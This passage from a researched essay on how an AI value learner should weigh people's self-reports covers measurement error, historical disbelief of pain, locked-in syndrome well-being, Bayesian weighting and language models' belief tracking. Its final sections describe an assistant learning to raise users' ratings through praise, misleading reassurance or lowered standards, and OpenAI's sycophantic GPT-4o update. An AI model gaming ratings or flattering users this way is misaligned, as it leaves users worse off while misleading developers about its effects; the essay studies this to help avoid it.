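where each term on the right is the correlation between two of the measures. If these are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, the answer is 0.64, so Ruth's reports have a correlation of 0.8 with her mood. The same method gives 0.6 for the friend's ratings and 0.5 for sleep. The reports come out best here, but nobody had to assume that at the start.

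The calculation goes wrong if two measures share an error. If Ruth tells her friend that she is fine when she isn't, the friend's ratings will contain the same error. That might raise the first correlation to 0.60, and her reports would then seem to correlate with her mood at 0.89. A neuromarker trained on reports can make them seem more accurate than they are in the same way. The three measures might also have something other than mood in common, such as tiredness. Pedersen and colleagues give the example of stacks of identical blocks, whose weight rises with their height even though a balance and a ruler measure different things.

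Consciousness researchers tend to prefer reports to other measures. For *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*, Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues asked 166 researchers who had attended the field's main conference in 2018 or 2019 to rank up to three of the best measures of whether someone consciously perceives something. The person's report of having seen it was chosen by 97. Only 38 chose a test in which people must say whether something was there even if they have to guess, 24 chose brain measures and 20 chose bodily measures such as pupil size. The question was about perceiving something in an experiment, so the answers don't show that these researchers would trust someone's report that they had a happy year.

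*Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* (Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), co-written by two of the survey's authors, shows how a problem with reports can spread to brain measures. The problem is how sure people have to be before they say that they saw something. Researchers often compare brain activity when people report seeing an image with activity when they report seeing nothing. A cautious participant will say "nothing" about some images that she faintly saw, so researchers may mistake signs of conscious seeing for unconscious processing. *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’* (Sandberg and Overgaard, 2025) replies that researchers have known the limits of subjective measures for decades and still find them useful. Both sides can be right. A learner should expect errors in people's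 reports, but it can't avoid them by switching to a brain measure that depends on the same reports.

### Operating on infants without anaesthesia

Infants can't describe their pain, and for much of the twentieth century surgeons operated on many of them with little or no anaesthesia. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* (Yuki, Matsunami et al., 2017) cites a finding from the 1980s that 77% of newborns having an operation to close a blood vessel near the heart received only a muscle relaxant, sometimes with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. A muscle relaxant doesn't relieve pain, but it stops a baby from struggling, which is one of the few ways a baby can show pain.

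Some scientists had explained such signs away. According to *History and Overview of Neonatal Pain*, Charles Darwin thought newborns' reactions to pain were only reflexes. In an influential study described by Gizmodo, Myrtle McGraw saw infants respond to pinpricks with a general startle and concluded that they didn't perceive pain as adults do. Kanwaljeet Anand, a doctor who later studied newborns having surgery, told Gizmodo that a pinprick is a minor injury and may not damage tissue. That made it a poor basis for predicting what an infant would feel during heart surgery.

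Safety was a reason as well as disbelief. *Anesthesia and the Developing Brain* explains that doctors limited anaesthesia because it could kill a small child by lowering blood pressure or stopping breathing, and *Fetal Pain* says that many cited the risks of opiates rather than evidence that newborns felt nothing. People also disagree about how common the practice was. In a 1991 letter in the Los Angeles Times, *Search for Relief From Pain*, the assistant director of an infant unit called it "totally baseless" to say that almost all premature babies had gone without anaesthetic until a few years earlier.

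Anand and colleagues tested the practice in a trial published in 1987, which Anand (2019) revisits in *Discovering Pain in Newborn Infants*. All sixteen premature babies received nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, and eight also received fentanyl, a strong painkiller. Yuki and colleagues report that the babies without fentanyl had more complications and higher levels of stress hormones for up to 24 hours. In a later trial of newborns having heart surgery, deeper anaesthesia was followed by fewer deaths.

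Stress hormones don't prove that a baby felt pain, because the body can react to surgery without any feeling. But the trials undermined the safety argument against the drugs, at least where staff could give them carefully. Parents also helped to change the practice. *To know where we came from* (Andersen, 2020) gives stories like Jill Lawson's as much credit as the trials. Her premature son Jeffrey had open-heart surgery without anaesthesia and later died.

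These infants couldn't report pain, and doctors sometimes dismissed their behaviour because of a theory about what infants could feel. A learner that counted only spoken reports would be just as likely to miss their pain.

### Patients whom doctors didn't believe

Adults can describe their pain, but a doctor who can't find a cause may not believe them. Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020) note in *The Revised IASP definition of pain* that reports of knee pain often don't match the damage visible on scans. Some pain also seems to come from changes in how the nervous system handles signals, without clear evidence of injury or nerve disease. Researchers think this contributes to many cases of fibromyalgia, back pain and headache. A doctor who trusted only scans would dismiss many of these patients.

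The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) revised its definition of pain in 2020. One of the notes IASP published with it reads: "A person’s report of an experience as pain should be respected." Raja and colleagues, who wrote the definition, had proposed in their draft that such a report "should be accepted as such and respected". They received 808 public responses to the draft, 42% from people living with pain or their carers. Some people who commented on this note raised the possibility that people misrepresent pain for gain. Others objected that calling pain "subjective" could suggest that it wasn't real, so Raja and colleagues used "personal" in the final notes.

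The shorter wording seems better for a value learner. Respecting a report means taking it seriously enough to investigate and offer help, without necessarily accepting every detail. According to another note, speech is only one way of expressing pain, and someone who can't communicate may still feel it.

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads a listener to believe someone less than they deserve. This wrongs the speaker as someone who knows things, and it deprives the listener of what the speaker could have told them. Doubt isn't unjust in itself. A doctor has a reason to question a patient's account of her sleep if a sleep tracker contradicts it, but he is relying on a stereotype if he questions it because he thinks women exaggerate.

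Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd, in *Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare* (2014), argue that ill people are especially vulnerable to being disbelieved, because others often assume that illness has made them confused or too emotional to be reliable. Their distress can then make others trust them less, even though it may be part of what they are trying to report.

If an AI system trained on medical records in which doctors had written "anxious" whenever they couldn't explain a woman's pain, it might learn the same prejudice, discounting women's reports and treating this as a correction for bias. Barrett and colleagues found that men and women describe their emotional lives differently in general but give similar momentary ratings. That justifies some doubt about general descriptions from either sex, but not discounting a woman's report that she is in pain now.

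Some patients never tell a doctor about their pain. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, about half of 51 severely paralysed patients had pain, and most of those said they did not tell clinical staff about it.

### Happy lives with locked-in syndrome

Locked-in syndrome, which usually follows a brainstem stroke, leaves people conscious but unable to speak or move their limbs. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association to ask how people with the syndrome rated their own lives, which others can easily assume must be miserable. Ninety-one replied (54%), and 65 gave enough answers for the analysis. They had lived with the syndrome for a median of eight years, and over half had recovered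 some speech or limb movement.

Patients rated their well-being on a scale from −5 (as bad as the worst period of their lives) to +5 (as good as the best period before the syndrome). Forty-seven of the 65 (72%) gave a rating of 0 or more, which Bruno and colleagues counted as happy. Half of this group gave +3 or higher. The other 18 were mostly very unhappy, with a median rating of −4.

The missing patients make the 72% uncertain. The 47 happy patients were only 28% of those invited, so the true share could be anywhere from 28%, if all the missing patients were unhappy, to 89%, if they were all happy. It is probably below 72%, because the most unhappy patients may not have replied, and those who skipped the key questions had more pain. Patients also needed a helper to fill in the form, and may not have wanted to complain in front of someone who looked after them. But unless helpers badly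 distorted the answers, even 28% is far more than an outsider who expected all the patients to be miserable would have guessed.

There are several ways to explain these reports, and more than one may be true of the same patient.

| Explanation | What it implies about "I'm happy" | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Real adaptation | The person has come to feel better | Good reports of momentary feelings, as well as good overall ratings |
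| Changed standards | The person feels the same but has a lower bar | Worse answers when the question fixes the bar |
| Outsiders' error | The person is right, and life was never as bad as others imagined | Relatives guess lower ratings than patients give |
| Adapted preferences | The person may feel good but has stopped wanting things that would improve life | The person takes up a new option when someone offers it |

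Patients who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy, as we would expect if they had really adapted. But unhappy patients may also have died sooner, leaving the happier ones to answer. Following the same patients over time helps a little. In *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015), nearly 75% of 39 patients reported a stable or better quality of life after six years, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*. That figure still leaves out anyone who died in between.

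Bruno and colleagues chose their scale to limit changes in standards. Someone who rates his life as "good, for a person in my condition" is using a different standard from everyone else, so the researchers asked patients to compare their lives with their own best and worst times. Memory could still distort that comparison. Research on people with paraplegia suggests that they remember their past as happier than other people remember theirs, which would lower their ratings. A patient who had forgotten how good his best years felt would rate his present life too highly.

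Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama's 2023 review, *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, notes that patients' quality of life is better than carers and relatives assume. People who imagine the syndrome probably think mostly about paralysis and not about the relationships that continue. In Bruno and colleagues' survey, 82% of patients were comfortable with their personal relationships, though only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important.

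The reports of a happy majority are no reason to ignore patients who say they are unhappy. Bruno and colleagues recommend telling newly affected patients that they have a good chance of a happy life, and postponing decisions about assisted death until their well-being has settled, which may take a year. BioEdge reports that the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu strongly attacked this optimistic picture in a letter to the journal. The survey can correct a new patient's belief that nobody in his position is ever happy, but it can't show that he is wrong about his misery today or which group he will end up in.

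Happiness also doesn't settle what treatment someone wants, so an assistant would have to ask. Only half of the happy patients wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. The rest may have enjoyed their lives but feared further brain damage, or they may have been less happy than they said.

### When people have learned to want less

The economist Amartya Sen has argued that people who live with deprivation for a long time often learn to expect little and be satisfied with it. For example, he cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about one in 40 widows did, although widows were a particularly deprived group. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished Indian women without clean water who had apparently felt no anger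 about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to question it. She concludes that governments should secure certain basic opportunities for everyone, whether or not people ask for them.

These examples count most against reports that others can check. If a doctor had found the widows malnourished, their answers about their health would have been wrong, but they could still have been right about their feelings. Sen's main point doesn't require them to have been wrong about their feelings, since he denies that feeling satisfied is enough for a good life. A hedonist could accept that the widows were content and still worry that hunger would shorten their lives.

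People sometimes extend this argument to disability and say that a paralysed man is content only because he has given up wanting to walk. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who is disabled, replies in *The Minority Body* (2016) that everyone's preferences adapt to their circumstances, so adaptation alone can't discredit them. To dismiss this man's contentment as mere adaptation, a critic has to assume that his disability makes his life worse, which many disabled people deny. The same reasoning would let a hostile society dismiss gay people who say they are glad to be gay. Barnes accepts that a disability can be bad in some respects, but she thinks dismissing disabled people's testimony this way is often a testimonial injustice.

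Barnes's reply seems right when the outsider has only a feeling that he would hate to live like that. It has less force where there is separate evidence of harm, as with hunger. The learner should therefore look for such evidence before it calls a preference adapted. Even if it finds some, it can offer the person something better without telling him that his happiness is false. In Bruno and colleagues' survey, patients who hadn't recovered any speech were more likely to be unhappy, so an assistant that looks after a contented locked-in man should still tell him about a new speech device, help him try it, and believe him if he then says he prefers blinking.

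## How a learner can calculate the weight of a report

One evening Ruth finishes meditating and rates her calm at 9 out of 10. How far her assistant should move its own estimate towards that 9 depends on how large the errors in such answers usually are. A simple model divides the answer into three parts:

report = feeling + shift + noise

The feeling is how calm Ruth actually is. The shift is what her beliefs add to her answer without changing the feeling, always in the same direction. Noise is the random variation in her answer, such as where her thumb lands on the slider.

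The assistant also has an expectation from before she answered, called the prior, perhaps based on people like her. Suppose the prior has a mean of 5 and a variance of 4. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the assistant expects her to be within 2 points of 5 on about two evenings in three. Suppose also that the noise has a variance of 1 and, for now, that there is no shift. The assistant then calculates

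weight = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance) = 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8

estimate = prior mean + weight × (report − prior mean) = 5 + 0.8 × (9 − 5) = 8.2

The formula for the weight comes from making the estimate's average squared error as small as possible. With a weight of w, the assistant ignores a share (1 − w) of the real difference between Ruth's calm and the prior mean, and takes in a share w of the error in her answer. If the two are unrelated, the average squared error is

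(1 − w)² × prior variance + w² × error variance

Ignoring Ruth altogether gives 4, and believing her completely gives 1. The lowest possible value is 0.8, which the assistant reaches by using the weight above. (The two figures match only because the noise variance is 1.)

The weight depends on what the listener already knows as well as on the report. An assistant that had followed Ruth for years might have a prior variance of only 1, so it would give the same answer a weight of 0.5. An assistant that has just met her should rely more on what she says.

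Suppose that Ruth's belief in meditation raises her answers by exactly 2 points. The assistant subtracts 2 from her answer, which leaves 7, and estimates 5 + 0.8 × (7 − 5) = 6.6. If 2 is only its best guess, with a variance of 4, that variance is added to the error variance. The weight falls to 4 ÷ (4 + 1 + 4) = 0.44 and the estimate to 5.9. The estimate is closer to the prior because the assistant trusts her answer less, even though it still thinks she exaggerates by about 2 points.

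| What the assistant assumes | Weight | Estimate | Standard deviation of the remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.80 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| A shift of exactly 2 | 0.80 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| A shift of about 2, with a variance of 4 | 0.44 | 5.9 | 1.5 |

These figures are approximate at best, because in practice scales stop at 10 and errors don't exactly follow a bell curve. An assistant can estimate the noise by asking the same question twice within a few minutes. The shift is harder to estimate, because experiments on placebos, memory and group beliefs give only a rough idea of its size and little information about any one person.

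Even a rough estimate of how reliable a report is can help a learner. Developers who train AI systems on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), often assume that all the ratings are equally reliable. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a system that adjusts how much it relies on a rating when psychological research predicts a bias. The system learned people's values more accurately, even though it detected bias imperfectly. The paper also warns that this approach can be paternalistic, because the system can overrule what people explicitly say.

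### A hundred people with the same belief

Suppose the assistant wants to know how calm the people in Ruth's meditation group are on average. A hundred of them answer, and their answers average 9. The prior is the same as before, and the noise now includes differences between members. Averaging cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.01. But if they all learned from one teacher that meditation brings calm, they may all have the same shift, and its variance stays at 4:

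weight = 4 ÷ (4 + 4 + 0.01) ≈ 0.5

estimate = 5 + 0.5 × (9 − 2 − 5) ≈ 6.0

The 99 extra reports moved the estimate from 5.9 to 6.0, and a million more would leave it at 6.0. If each member's shift were unrelated to everyone else's, the error variance would be only 5 ÷ 100 = 0.05, the weight 0.99 and the estimate 7.0. An assistant that wrongly assumed this would also be far too confident, because it would expect to be within about 0.2 points of the truth when its typical error was about 2.

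Reports from other traditions help if their shifts are different. With large groups from four traditions whose shifts are unrelated, the error variance falls to about 1 and the weight rises to 0.8. But suppose half of the shift's variance comes from an expectation common to all four, such as the idea that holy people are serene. The error variance is then 2 + 2 ÷ 4 = 2.5 and the weight is 0.62. The weight could never rise above 0.67, however many traditions the assistant added. The calculation also assumes that people in all these traditions have the same average feeling, which may not be true.

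### When the belief raises the feeling

If Ruth's belief has made her 2 points calmer, subtracting 2 from her answer is a mistake, because it removes calm that she really feels. The assistant should instead raise its prior from 5, the average for people who don't share her belief, to 7, the average for believers. The estimate then becomes 7 + 0.8 × (9 − 7) = 8.6. When the belief changed only what she said, the estimate from the same answer was 6.6.

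Ruth's answers can't show which estimate is right. They should average 7 whether the belief changes only her answers, so that she adds 2 to a calm that averages 5, or changes the feeling, so that her calm itself averages 7. The variance is 5 in both cases, so any answer she gives is equally likely under either explanation. An assistant that began by thinking the explanations equally probable would still think so after a thousand evenings. Its best estimate for tonight would be 7.6, halfway between the two estimates, and it would know that this was about a point too high or too low even without the noise.

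### Why more behaviour doesn't settle it

The assistant can't learn the shift just by watching everything else that Ruth does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate what people value from how irrational they are. They describe a person by a reward function, which records what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any set of values, some planner would produce that behaviour from those values.

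Suppose Ruth meditates every evening. She may value meditating and be good at getting what she values. She may hate it and always do the opposite of what she wants. Or she may value nothing and meditate whatever happens. All three accounts predict the same behaviour, so watching her for another year would not show which is true.

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, at least if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The three odd accounts of Ruth are about as short as any account could be. A sensible account has to include many facts about human bias, such as that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Reversing a sensible account, so that Ruth wants the opposite and acts against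 what she wants, adds almost nothing to its length.

The theorem is about values, but it also applies to reports, because speaking is a behavior. Ruth's 9 could come from a calm of 9 that she reports accurately, a calm of 7 to which she adds 2 points, or a calm of 1 if she reads the scale backwards.

Nobody would take the backwards scale seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and how irrational they are, and often agree. People must therefore share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which don't come from observation alone. A learner needs some of these too, but some are more doubtful than others. It is much safer to assume that people who scream and say they are in agony are in pain than to assume that meditators add 2 points to their calm.

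The problem doesn't depend on such strange possibilities. In Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*,

 a simulated user repeatedly chooses between options that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and an AI system sees only the choices. Suppose a café serves a good lunch half the time, but one customer remembers 40% of the bad lunches as good. He experiences it as good 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. His choices will follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased customer whose café really is good 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that for this kind of bias, no method that uses only the choices can do better than guessing which customer is biased.

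They also show that interfering can help. If the system makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives up on it, but a user with confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what he already believes, keeps choosing it. The test works because this bias depends on the user's beliefs, so it can fail for someone who misreads outcomes at a constant rate. An assistant shouldn't disrupt Ruth's evenings to find out whether she has confirmation bias, but it could wait for a week when building work next door interrupts her meditation and see whether her ratings fall.

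A learner can also get information about a person's beliefs from other sources. De Font-Reaulx notes that if an AI system already knows that Ben hates anchovies, it has reason to think he took the can by mistake. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites a method by Gong and Zhang that estimates a person's values and their beliefs about how the world works at the same time. Such methods still need assumptions about how people turn beliefs into actions.

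### What a wrong model of people does to the estimate

Any learner's model of human error will be partly wrong, so it matters how much a small mistake in the model affects the estimate. In the example with Ruth, the effect is limited. If the assistant subtracts 2 when she has no shift, its estimate is too low by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and halving the mistake would halve that error.

Learning from behaviour can be more sensitive to errors in the learner's model of a person. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that this model can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead the learner to badly wrong values. Their proof relies on a hypothetical person whose behaviour is unusual at exactly the actions in the learner's data. Real people are unlikely to be biased in this way.

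Hong and colleagues also found a condition under which the error in the inferred values grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Roughly, as an outcome becomes more valuable, a person must never turn back to an option they had already come to like less. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Experiments with simulated biases and with people playing a simple moon-landing game supported this result, although the paper also gives a navigation problem in which the condition fails.

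For ratings, the equivalent condition would be that feeling calmer never leads Ruth to give a lower number. This probably holds on most evenings, but it might fail over several years if practice makes her a stricter judge of her own calm.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that know how a simulated person is irrational with learners that assume the person mostly picks the best option, with some random mistakes. The wrong assumption reduced accuracy much more than the irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks towards a small reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes random mistakes concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

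A learner can also be wrong about what a person could have said. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that in the most extreme case, such a mistake makes a learner update strongly towards the opposite of what someone values. Suppose a clinic's form offers Ruth only "fine" and "very good", but the assistant thinks she could also have ticked "bad" or "terrible". After a bad day, she ticks "fine" because it is the worst answer available, and the assistant records that her day was decent.

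Something similar happens on ordinary scales, because some people use only a few round numbers. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that this habit has a large effect on life-satisfaction data and that education helps predict who has it. When researchers controlled for income but ignored the habit, education seemed to do little for life satisfaction, or even to reduce it. If Ruth only answers 0, 5 or 10, her assistant should treat a 5 as covering a wide range of feelings.

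### Data that can separate the parts

To estimate the shift, a learner needs evidence whose errors differ from those in the report. Every method depends on an assumption that could be false.

| Evidence | What it helps to reveal | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary reports at random times | How much general beliefs distort a person's summary of their life | Asking doesn't change the feeling, and the belief doesn't also alter answers on the spot |
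| The same person before and after a change of belief | The belief's total effect on the report | Nothing else important changed, including how the person uses the scale |
| Ratings by people who know the person | Errors that these people don't share | They don't hold the same belief or simply repeat what the person told them |
| Anchoring vignettes (ratings of imaginary people's lives) | How someone uses a particular scale | Everyone pictures the same life and judges it by the standard they use for their own |
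| Calibration questions with the same right answer for everyone | How someone uses scales in general | The habit carries over to questions about feelings |
| Reports from several traditions | Shifts that come from one tradition's teaching | The traditions expect different things, and their members' feelings are comparable |

The first assumption in the table is uncertain because Kanwal and Tran treat asking about a preference as a way of changing it. Comparisons over time are also uncertain because people may come to use the scale differently. *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation* gives the example of people who rate their life satisfaction at 5 before therapy or a cash gift and at 5.5 afterward. Looking back, they say their earlier 5 was really a 3. If they are right, they gained 2.5 points instead of 0.5. But the correction relies on memory, and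 people who believe therapy helped them may remember their earlier lives as worse than they were.

Even if Ruth always used the scale the same way, a before-and-after comparison would not separate the two effects of belief. Suppose she stops believing in meditation but continues to practise, and her ratings drop from 9 to 7. She may have become less calm, or she may have stopped giving the answer she thought a meditator should give. If she also starts sleeping badly and her sister finds her more irritable, she probably has become less calm.

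Outside evidence like the sister's can be useful even when it isn't very accurate. In the case where the assistant estimates Ruth's calm at 5.9, with a standard deviation of 1.5, her sister, who has no view on meditation, rates it 7. The sister's ratings have an error variance of 3, three times that of Ruth's own answers. Combining her rating with the assistant's estimate moves the estimate to 6.4 and cuts the standard deviation to 1.1. Adding 99 fellow believers to the group average cut the standard deviation only from 1.5 to 1.4.

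### Calibration with grey circles

The best-developed of these methods deals with differences in how people use numbers. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, point out that well-being ratings alone can't reveal these differences, because people also differ in how they are doing. So they asked people to rate things that are the same for everyone. They showed people circles in various shades of grey and asked how dark each one was, from 0 to 100. They also asked about the curviness of lines, the size of a region on an invented continent, and short descriptions of imaginary situations.

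They found that one person's answers are roughly a straight-line function of another's. Each person therefore needs only two numbers, a "shifter" for how high they tend to answer and a "stretcher" for how widely they spread their answers. As an invented example, suppose people on average rate three circles at 30, 50 and 70, while Ruth rates them at 45, 55 and 65. Then

Ruth's answer = 30 + 0.5 × the average person's answer

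and if she uses the scale in the same way for her life, her life satisfaction of 70 corresponds to an average person's 80.

The main sample was 3,358 Americans who do paid online tasks. Those who gave higher ratings to the circles and other pictures also tended to report higher well-being, though the correlation was only 0.12. The darkness of a circle doesn't affect anyone's happiness, so this suggests that people's general habits with scales slightly affect their well-being ratings. The correlation was 0.39 for the imaginary situations, but people may have filled in missing details from their own lives, which would also raise the correlation. The economist Angus Deaton had already raised this kind of objection to such vignettes.

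Age, income and religiousness helped to predict how people used the scales, so some differences between religious and non-religious people's ratings could come from how they use the scales. Adjusting for scale use hardly affected the links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age or income, but it changed several of the same links for anxiety. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this to people using the scale more similarly near the average answer for life satisfaction than near the average for anxiety. After they removed differences in scale use and random error, the variation in well-being between people fell by more than half.

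The method is less useful for a single person. Benjamin and colleagues warn that corrections to an individual's ratings are biased and noisy when they rely on few calibration questions, so they designed their adjustments for averages and other statistics about groups. People's rating habits also change. When they asked again around seven weeks later, about half of the variation in the shifter persisted, compared with nearly 90% for the stretcher. An assistant could ask Ruth more calibration questions over several months, but she might tire of answering them.

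Two reviewers for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, praised the method but wanted more evidence. Alberto Prati asked how well it works with only two or three calibration questions, which is all that most surveys have room for. Caspar Kaiser wanted more varied samples and comparisons with older methods. A revised version with data from a large representative survey had not yet come out when they wrote.

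Calibration also can't detect the shift that matters most in Ruth's case. If she calls herself calm because that is what meditators say, she may still judge grey circles as everyone else does. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the differences in how people use scales come from general habits, and the rest are specific to the subject of the question. A belief about meditation would probably affect only answers related to meditation, so the assistant needs people like her sister as well.

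### Whether language models keep belief and fact apart

The learner will often be a language model that reads what people write. To use any of these methods, it has to keep "Ruth believes this" separate from "this is true". If Ruth meditates because she believes it will cure her asthma, that belief explains her choice and suggests that she may overrate how well she breathes, so the model has to record the belief without treating it as true.

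Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested whether language models can tell belief, knowledge and fact apart, and published their final results the following year. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, describes the test, which put 13,000 questions to 24 models. In one task, the user states a belief and then asks "Do I believe that?" The correct answer is always yes, even if the belief is false. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time for true beliefs but 64.4% for false ones. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason step by step, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models often tried to correct the false belief instead of confirming that the user held it.

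The newer models correctly recognised a false belief 95% of the time when it belonged to someone like "Mary", but only 62.6% of the time when it belonged to the user. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that, for third-person beliefs, the newer models were only 1.6% less accurate when the belief was false than when it was true, compared with 15.5% for older models. A simple precaution might therefore be to have the model work from notes about "Ruth" instead of reading her messages as the user's.

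All of those models are now old. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested ten open-weight models, including some released in 2026, and found that the problem remained but depended on the wording. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "I vaguely remember", it was 50 points lower, but with "I seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher. The five largest models did well when users said they were 80% confident of something false, but their accuracy dropped by 18 to 48 points when users said they were 100% confident.

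The models seem to judge whether a claim is true when they are asked whether someone believes it. They were right about false beliefs 25% of the time when their written reasoning checked whether the claim was true, compared with 76% when it didn't. Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false beliefs from 48% to 81% for phrases such as "I believe" and "I think". Telling them that they must check lowered it to 37%. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading closed models, which may behave differently. But for the models they did test, a designer can remove much of the error by asking separately what Ruth believes and whether it is true.

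A model can also make the opposite mistake and accept a belief as fact. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on false statements written in 19 styles. The models were more likely to accept "Remember that London is the capital of France" than "My brother believes the capital of France is London." Formal language and appeals to authority were also persuasive. Larger models were generally harder to persuade, but all the models tested had 30 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. A learner with this weakness would give more weight to a confident meditation teacher than to a hesitant student, even if neither had better evidence.

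The necessary distinction seems to exist inside the models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Zhu and colleagues, who could use the internal activity of two small models to read off a character's belief and the true state of the world separately. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports components in another model that respond when a belief no longer matches the world. They also respond when a photograph is out of date, so they seem to detect many kinds of mismatch.

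Keeping track of several people's beliefs through a long conversation is harder. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a rerun of part of FANToM, a 2023 test in which people join and leave a conversation and so miss some of what the others say. GPT-5.5 correctly answered every question about who believed or knew what in 67.4% of the scenarios. Graduate students scored 87.5% in the original study, and GPT-4 scored 12.3% in 2023. Some of the answers GPT-5.5 was marked down for may not be errors, because the official answer is debatable in at least one scenario.

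Even a correct note can mislead the next model that reads it. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models and found that the word "thinks" makes both models and people more likely to attribute a false belief to someone. A note that says "Ruth thinks she is calm" may therefore suggest that she isn't. The assistant should instead record her exact words and the question it asked. It should store its estimate of 5.9 separately, with the shift of 2 that it assumed, so that it can redo the calculation if that assumption turns out to be wrong.

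## What happens when an AI system acts on reports

So far Ruth's assistant has only tried to estimate how she feels. Suppose its developer now rewards it whenever she gives a high rating. Her ratings then become weaker evidence, because the assistant can raise them without making her life better.

| What the assistant does | Why her rating goes up |
|---|---|
| Finds her a job at a day clinic | Her days are better |
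| Praises her for how calm she has become | She enjoys the praise for a while, or feels she should live up to it |
| Tells her that good meditators are rarely tense | She mistakes her tension for calm, or stops mentioning it |
| Keeps comparing her with people who are worse off | She lowers the bar for a good evening |

The reward can be the same in every row, even though finding her a job is by far the hardest option. The assistant doesn't need to plan any of this, because training strengthens whatever behavior tended to come before a high rating.

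A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions of an assistant on so many users that random noise averages out. The versions differ in how much they improve people's feelings, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and in how much they inflate people's answers, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If the two are unrelated, real improvement makes up only a fifth of the variance:

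0.1² ÷ (0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.2

The top-rated version will typically beat the average by about 0.56 points, but only about 0.11 of that comes from people feeling better. Testing on more users wouldn't help. If the versions that inflate answers also tend to make life worse, with a correlation stronger than −0.5, the top-rated version will on average leave people feeling worse than one picked at random.

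Earlier, the assistant gave Ruth's answers a weight of 0.8 because most of the variation in them came from her feelings. Once it has learned to change her answers without changing her feelings, that weight is too high.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because the updated model was sycophantic. A sycophantic AI system agrees with its users or flatters them without justification. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

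OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

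Users' approval then misled OpenAI again. Before releasing the update, the company tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The testers' unease was also a first-person report, and it proved better evidence than the approval of a larger group of users. The testers may have been judging how the model behaved, while users were reacting to answers that pleased them. People remember this case because the testers were right, so it doesn't show that a tester's hunch should usually outweigh users' approval. But OpenAI could have investigated the disagreement before releasing the update.

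### Better moods without better health

A thumbs-up rates an answer and is only weak evidence of how someone's life is going. A trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that developers could avoid this problem by rewarding good moods instead.

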